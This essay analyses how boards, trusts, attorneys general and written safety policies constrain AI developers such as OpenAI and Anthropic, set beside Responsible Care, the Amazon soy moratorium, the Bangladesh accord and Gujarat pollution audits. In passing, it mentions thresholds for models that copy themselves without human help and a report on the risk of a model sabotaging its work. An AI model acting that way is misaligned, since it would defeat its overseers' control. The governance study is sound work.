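Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter see the same failure at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts followed, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension investments. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream business.

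Gioino reports that Unilever's market value also fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the directors' decision. A company that size can lose value for many other reasons, so the decision probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had likewise "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed, the directors who worried about safety left, and prominent safety researchers later left too. He is right about Altman and the directors, but the researchers' departures are less clear evidence. Some might have left anyway as OpenAI became more commercial, and a group of safety researchers had already left by 2021 to found Anthropic.

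### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried a different design in 2023, when it gave a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special share to elect and remove directors. The Trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors they could elect rose in steps, with the aim of reaching a majority.

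Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They act through the directors they pick and the advice they give. Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers even if a rival might get to market first.

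#### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organisation; and Christiano, who had left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit for alignment research. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms, can stay indefinitely, and must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone.

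By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving, and one of the five seats was empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month.

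Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, worried before Stubbs joined that nobody then on the Trust specialised in the risk of losing control of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be a little harsh, since national security experts know something about dangerous technology and Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But trustees who can't judge a technical warning themselves will have to rely on someone who can, quite possibly someone at Anthropic.

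The Trust has mostly elected experienced executives as directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by late October.

That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. By leaving a seat empty, the trustees gave up their majority for about five months. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines during those months. No such split has become public, and directors don't always side with whoever elected them.

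#### What the share sale changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share sale, describes a second special share. The seven founders hold it jointly, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however few ordinary shares they keep. If a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, the share lapses once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

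General shareholder votes fill three of Anthropic's seven board seats, so a majority of the founders can choose those directors. The Trust elects the other four, but the board's nominating committee can refuse the trustees' choice for one of those seats and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee and the employees both opposed the trustees, the trustees would be sure of controlling only three of the seven seats.

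In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the Trust gained power. When loops found no such rule in the company's charter, loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes Anthropic's structure workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will back off before they do too much damage. That would reassure an investor, but it is the main weakness for someone who wants the Trust to stop a profitable but dangerous project, since investors would have most reason to use the switch when safety cost them the most money. Fried was speaking before the prospectus appeared. Public shareholders now have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they probably couldn't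 override the trustees without the founders.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Altman and OpenAI's staff formed a similar alliance in 2023 and won without casting a vote, whereas Anthropic has given its founders and employees votes. This may make a public collapse less likely, because the trustees can see in advance when they would lose. It also means they can do little against a united company, though they could still have a lot of influence if the founders or staff disagreed among themselves.

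Suppliers also have influence over Anthropic. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in shares without general votes. But Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Anthropic had about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic, and suppliers also need a customer that size to stay in business.

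It is unclear whether a decision about a dangerous model would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to let its board decide on a contested release. He called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. There is no public record of the trustees forcing Anthropic to do something it opposed. They may have had no reason to, or their private advice may have been enough.

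### Conditions from two attorneys general

The strongest limits on OpenAI's leaders came from outside the company. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit as a minority shareholder that mainly made grants. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan. OpenAI wanted the new structure partly because it needed to raise money, so it had good reason to negotiate.

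Under the October 2025 deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The company's charter puts the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit on safety and security. The attorneys general can meet senior staff four times a year and the foundation's board twice, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

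This is better evidence of constraint than anything known about Karnofsky's seat. OpenAI had published its plan, so outsiders can compare it with the result, and the company gave up freedom it had tried to obtain. Safety groups can take some of the credit. They and other critics had campaigned against the plan for months, and a lawyer who took part thinks the campaign gave the attorneys general more confidence to act.

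The deal also had drawbacks. The nonprofit was supposed to have exclusive control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) under the earlier structure. The company can now sell such a system like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the foundation uses its powers. Soon after the deal, the safety committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

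Two people, Zico Kolter and Christiano, serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. Kolter chairs the committee. Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and may attend the company's board meetings but not vote there. Together they have more formal power than Karnofsky had, because the foundation's directors can replace the company's entire board if enough of them agree.

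The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement, and employees can't defeat them by resigning, as they could OpenAI's directors in 2023. Fried expects the company to ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if the structure makes a share sale difficult, and they could refuse. But they can't make people work at OpenAI, so a foundation that dismissed Altman again would still have to persuade the staff to stay.

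## Written safety promises and who can enforce them

Few of AI companies' published safety promises have an enforcer like the two attorneys general in OpenAI's case, though safety groups helped write some of the promises. Chemical makers, soy traders and clothing brands have made similar promises for decades, and there is fairly good evidence on what some of those achieved.

### What makes a promise binding

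A binding promise has a measurable condition, someone outside the company who can check whether the company has met it, and a penalty for breaking it. A company that cares only about money weighs expected costs, as in the bargaining model of protest, so it keeps its promise if the expected penalty is larger than what it would save by breaking it.

Suppose a factory owner promises to install a $2 million filter and will lose $10 million if an inspector proves there isn't one. If the chance of proof is 50%, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the owner buys the filter. If the promise is only to "reduce pollution where practical", an inspector with full access may still be unable to prove the owner broke it. If the chance of proof falls to 10%, the expected penalty is $1 million, and skipping the filter is cheaper.

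Companies also keep promises because their staff believe in them or their customers care. The model leaves out another possibility, that a company can rewrite its promise instead of breaking it, and this matters a great deal for AI companies.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it made compulsory for its members. It had about 180 member companies by the end of the 1990s.

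*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the programme could enforce. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law often restricts how competitors can punish one another.

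King and Lenox used the US government's public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility of its size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than was typical for their industry were more likely to be members. After 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain because the difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. That comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or have had fewer cheap improvements left to make.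 The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme made its members improve faster, but weaker reason to think it slowed their improvement.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The association could have truthfully advertised that figure, even though its members were improving no faster than before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

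They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to police itself. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Plant operators therefore had reason to listen to the institute.

Responsible Care later became stricter. An industry representative said in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the study had directly helped to improve the programme. If so, two academics using public data did some of the enforcement that the association had not done.

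### Soy traders and the Amazon

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American grain traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of the Amazon forest. Two months later, trade associations whose members handled 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon announced that those members would stop buying soy from newly cleared land there. The associations initially agreed to a two-year moratorium, then kept renewing it, and made it indefinite in 2016.

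The condition was simple and could be checked by satellite. A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies compared maps of soy fields with the government's maps of deforestation and drew up a yearly list of farms that had broken the rule. Traders had to consult the list before buying. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that in the 2018–19 season the group monitored an area equal to 98% of the soy-producing area, though it checked only clearings larger than 25 hectares.

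*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that in the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%. In Mato Grosso, the main soy state, at least 627 soy properties had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the moratorium. Farmers seem to have taken the traders more seriously than the law. The moratorium was also easier to obey, since it covered only the part of a farm that grew soy.

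Deforestation was already falling before 2006, partly because the government had tightened enforcement. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) estimates the moratorium's own effect by comparing clearing before and after 2006, on land suited to soy and other land, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium didn't apply. In the Amazon, the yearly rate of clearing on soy-suitable land fell by 0.98 percentage points relative to other land. The equivalent fall in the Cerrado was 0.42 points, which the moratorium can't explain. Subtracting it leaves 0.56 points, and the full model, fitted to all the locations together, gives 0.66, plus or minus 0.32.

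On that estimate, the moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in ten years, plus or minus 9,000, or roughly a third of what would otherwise have been cleared on the land in question.

In Mato Grosso, the same study found that the moratorium had no clear effect on land that the working group did not monitor and the owner had not entered in the public property register. Where land was both monitored and registered, yearly clearing fell by 1.53 points. The traders' threat was nominally the same everywhere, so this is good evidence that a penalty does little unless someone can identify who broke the rules.

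But the moratorium didn't require much. Gibbs and colleagues estimated that the Amazon's already cleared land suitable for soy covered more than six times the area planted with soy in 2014, so farmers could plant more without clearing new land. It might have been much harder to keep the traders in the agreement if it had meant losing a large part of their supply.

#### The competition-law challenge

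The moratorium worked because nearly all the big buyers acted together. That also made it legally vulnerable, since competitors who jointly refuse to buy from someone can break competition law even if their motive is good. Farmers had long objected that the traders were punishing them for land clearing that Brazilian law allowed.

According to the Wikipedia article *Amazon Soy Moratorium*, Brazil's competition regulator, CADE, ordered in late September 2025 that the moratorium be suspended from January 1, 2026. Campaign groups warned that an area about the size of Portugal could be at risk. The agreement had been renewed voluntarily for nineteen years, but this gave it no legal protection.

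### The Bangladesh factory accord

A contract can give the outside party a right to sue. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the accord covered about 1,600 factories.

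Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the accord's staff published the findings with deadlines for repairs. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop ordering from factories that refused to make them. If a brand didn't do this, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision. The unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both. The brands' names stayed confidential, which spared them some embarrassment. In one settlement, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers' factories.

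Walmart and Gap stayed out and helped found a rival programme, which gave unions no right to bring a case. Gap had objected to the legal liability. The rival programme also got hundreds of factories inspected and repaired, so legal enforcement wasn't the only way to get results in the years after Rana Plaza. But unions in the original programme could bring a case long after journalists had stopped covering the disaster, which matters for repairs that take years.

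### Frontier safety policies

AI companies' best-known written promises, usually called frontier safety policies, began as a safety group's idea. In 2023 ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, was working with Christiano on a plan for AI developers to tie their safeguards to what their models could do. The team soon became a separate nonprofit, METR, which now describes the work as a prototype on which many developers have based their policies.

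Anthropic (2023) published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy sorted models into danger levels. A model would reach the third level if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack, for example with a biological weapon, or if it completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to make its systems secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before releasing it, Anthropic would have to show that experts could not get seriously dangerous help from it.

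The policy also committed Anthropic to testing a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. Anthropic would set the tests to trigger a warning when a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because four is less than six, a model that narrowly passed one test should not have been able to reach the dangerous level before the next.

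Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause or delay. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The 2023 policy was fairly strong on measurable conditions but weak on enforcement. Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it promised to publish them "where possible". The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A breach carried no penalty beyond any embarrassment it caused. Unlike the unions in Bangladesh, ARC Evals had no right to inspect anything or to object if Anthropic broke its promises.

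#### What the policy achieved

The idea spread quickly. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI. They also say the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. ARC Evals deserves some of the credit, but governments also pushed for these policies. Britain had asked developers for them before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish them.

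The policy also seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the full set of third-level safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards and says they came at "reasonable costs". This may be the clearest example of an outside group's written framework leading to a costly change at a frontier developer, though the evidence is the company's own account. Anthropic's founders already worried about such weapons and might have built the classifiers anyway.

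#### Small changes before the large one

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported three lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from other tests, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged, plausibly, that none of this had created much risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

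Anthropic had good technical reasons for these changes, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But people had been able to notice the lapses only because the original conditions were precise. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that the company had fallen short of the looser version.

In May 2025, when it switched on the third-level safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the threats they had to withstand. The security standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question didn't depend much on employees stealing a model. That may be right, but the company was able to change the standard just before it had to meet it.

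### The promise to pause, 2023 and 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic may pause but doesn't promise to |
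| Who decides | Test results trigger a pause; the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on competitors' risks |
| What outsiders may check | Test results, where Anthropic can publish them | Redacted risk reports every three to six months; outside review in limited cases; a yearly outside check on procedure |

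Anthropic would still have to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or are close to having one, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to match those competitors' safeguards.

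Neither situation covers a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. People worried about roughly this situation when they asked companies to promise to pause.

The definition of "highly capable" also leaves a lot to judgment, and outsiders can't observe most of what it depends on. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic explains that if a normal year's progress multiplied effective compute by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. In July it added that a model would not qualify if AI had greatly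 sped up research but other obstacles had kept overall progress steady.

The same definition determines when Anthropic must let outsiders review a risk report. It must do so only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic can also allow reviews that aren't required, and it wrote in February that it was already running pilot reviews.

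#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

This argument is stronger than it may sound, but it depends on how much Anthropic's presence reduces the risk from other developers, which nobody can measure. Suppose Anthropic and three other developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If Anthropic stops, the total falls from four points to three, unless its absence makes the other three more dangerous. Its presence therefore lowers the total only if it reduces the others' combined risk by more than the one point it adds. Anthropic clearly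 believes that it does. The argument also works better against a long halt than against a delay of a few weeks, from which a leading company could probably recover.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to use than expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Some of the stronger safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND Corporation report that found security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

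Williams and Freund point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to spend heavily or stop. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, though it wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold from the policy. However, it had already published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which the old policy would have required only above the threshold.

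#### Was it ever a promise?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepted significant responsibility for the change. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy had always had language about dropping key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

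One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and that the policy could have included that condition if that was the plan.

The critic's argument is stronger. In 2023 the exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but Williams and Freund found this wording in a footnote. Anthropic had said in its statement about the British proposals that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy. In May 2025, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without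 adequate safeguards.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some have stopped believing any AI company's promises. Williams and Freund are more forgiving, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and prefer an honest policy to one it would have ignored. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent, since a company that gave up a lot to stop work would have convinced people of the danger in a way that a report can't.

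They also list promises that Anthropic could have made but didn't, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These would have put Anthropic at little disadvantage even if every competitor ignored them, so the argument about competition doesn't explain why they're missing.

Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the choice it feared, between pausing and falling behind. That means the company withdrew its promise to pause before anyone could see whether it would keep that promise at the risk of falling behind.

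#### A promise with a prosecutor

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer, though a public prosecution might do more damage than the fine. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

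Anthropic meets these requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company could separate the two just to keep its legal paperwork tidy, but doing so also lets it make its more ambitious statements in the voluntary policy, which is harder for a prosecutor to use.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technology, grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

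Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute has long called for drastic action on AI, and several of the reviewers share its fears, so the grades are probably stricter than most experts would give. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to inspect and modify. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

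Williams and Freund worried in March that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. The index doesn't show whether those companies did, since all four companies faced the same competition and lack of regulation.

An index like this lets an outsider monitor companies for the public, but it penalizes them only mildly. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that it was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that five of the nine had answered its survey, after almost no interest at first. Answering a survey takes a company very little effort, though. The reviewers also relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, whereas King and Lenox had emissions records that the law required.

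### Rules that companies write together

If no company will pause alone, companies could write rules together. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft made an early attempt at cooperation in 2016, when they founded the Partnership on AI. Universities and campaign groups joined, and people from outside the companies got half the board seats. The partnership published research and recommended practices, but it could not require members to follow its recommendations.

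Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It wrote that it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted governments to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had come to believe that the partnership would not support a ban. Resigning let Access Now withdraw its name from the process, but the partnership carried on without it, so the companies evidently didn't think the threat of resignation warranted much of a concession. Other members may have seen results that Access Now didn't.

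The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that in 2026 the three companies started planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they want to launch by the end of that year or early in 2027. The body could settle some of the technical questions that caused Anthropic's thresholds to fail, such as which test results show that a model is dangerous. If all three companies adopted the same threshold, none would fall behind the other two by respecting it.

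The record of Responsible Care is a reason for caution. In the Tuck article, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. A body run by three competitors would have to get both the pressure and the checks from outside. The soy traders came close to this by including campaign groups and government agencies in the working group that listed violators, but they still depended on satellites that the government paid for.

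### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

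Anthropic did this nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, and nothing in the public text of its policy appears to have required it. That is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. It also means Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it without breaking a promise. Outsiders can't see when a training run starts, so they will mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

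A few days later, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. A small effect makes sense because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. The forecast depends on a model of AI progress that could be badly wrong, and it covers only the speed of that progress. Six weeks of security work could matter more than three days of delay if it stops someone from stealing the next model.

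Anthropic probably gives something up by delaying, so the delay may meet one of the two conditions for a constraint. The other is that a safety group caused it. Many groups had asked for a slowdown, and Anthropic's staff include people who used to work for them, but Amodei's announcement doesn't show that any of them changed the decision.

#### The antitrust suit

Competitors who want to slow AI development together face the same legal problem as the soy traders. On September 18, 2026, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman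 had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since US law generally allows competitors to reach the same view separately and say so in public. Proving this may be difficult while the companies are still releasing competing models. But a suit can affect companies' behaviour before a court rules on it, because cautious lawyers may advise executives to stop discussing slowdowns at all. In November, for *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

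Guidance would help most with shared tests and information about threats, which don't limit what anyone sells. An agreement among competitors to delay their products is much harder to defend, and a standards body that punished members for releasing a model too early might face the same objection. Anthropic decided on its six-week delay alone, so the delay avoids this problem but leaves competitors free to keep training.

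## Inspectors who depend on the company for access

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it has delayed a training run unless the company lets them in. Some AI companies now let inspectors in, and a few inspectors have desks in the offices. But the company picks them and can usually ask them to leave. Factory inspectors have worked on similar terms for decades, and economists ran an experiment to see what happens when the terms change.

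### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and report to the regulator.

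As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, barred audit firms from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

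The researchers put a randomly chosen half of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the other plants went on hiring their own auditors. They assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

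Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of those other plants. For particles in boiler smoke, the plants' own auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with about a fifth of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant had complied, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

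About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new rules were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Capping the readings of a few extremely dirty comparison plants shrinks that gap by a third to nearly a half. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor.

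### Which safeguards did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because the researchers introduced them together. But several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant had complied when the researchers had assigned it there. So the old system's tendency to attract dishonest firms can't fully explain its problems. Higher income alone can't explain the change either, since a firm that could now afford to do honest work would have done it everywhere.

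Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. There is weaker evidence that re-checks mattered by themselves. After a college re-checked one of a firm's clients under the old rules, that firm's other reports under those rules became more accurate. Certificates and the three-year limit had been in force all along and had not been enough to make reports accurate.

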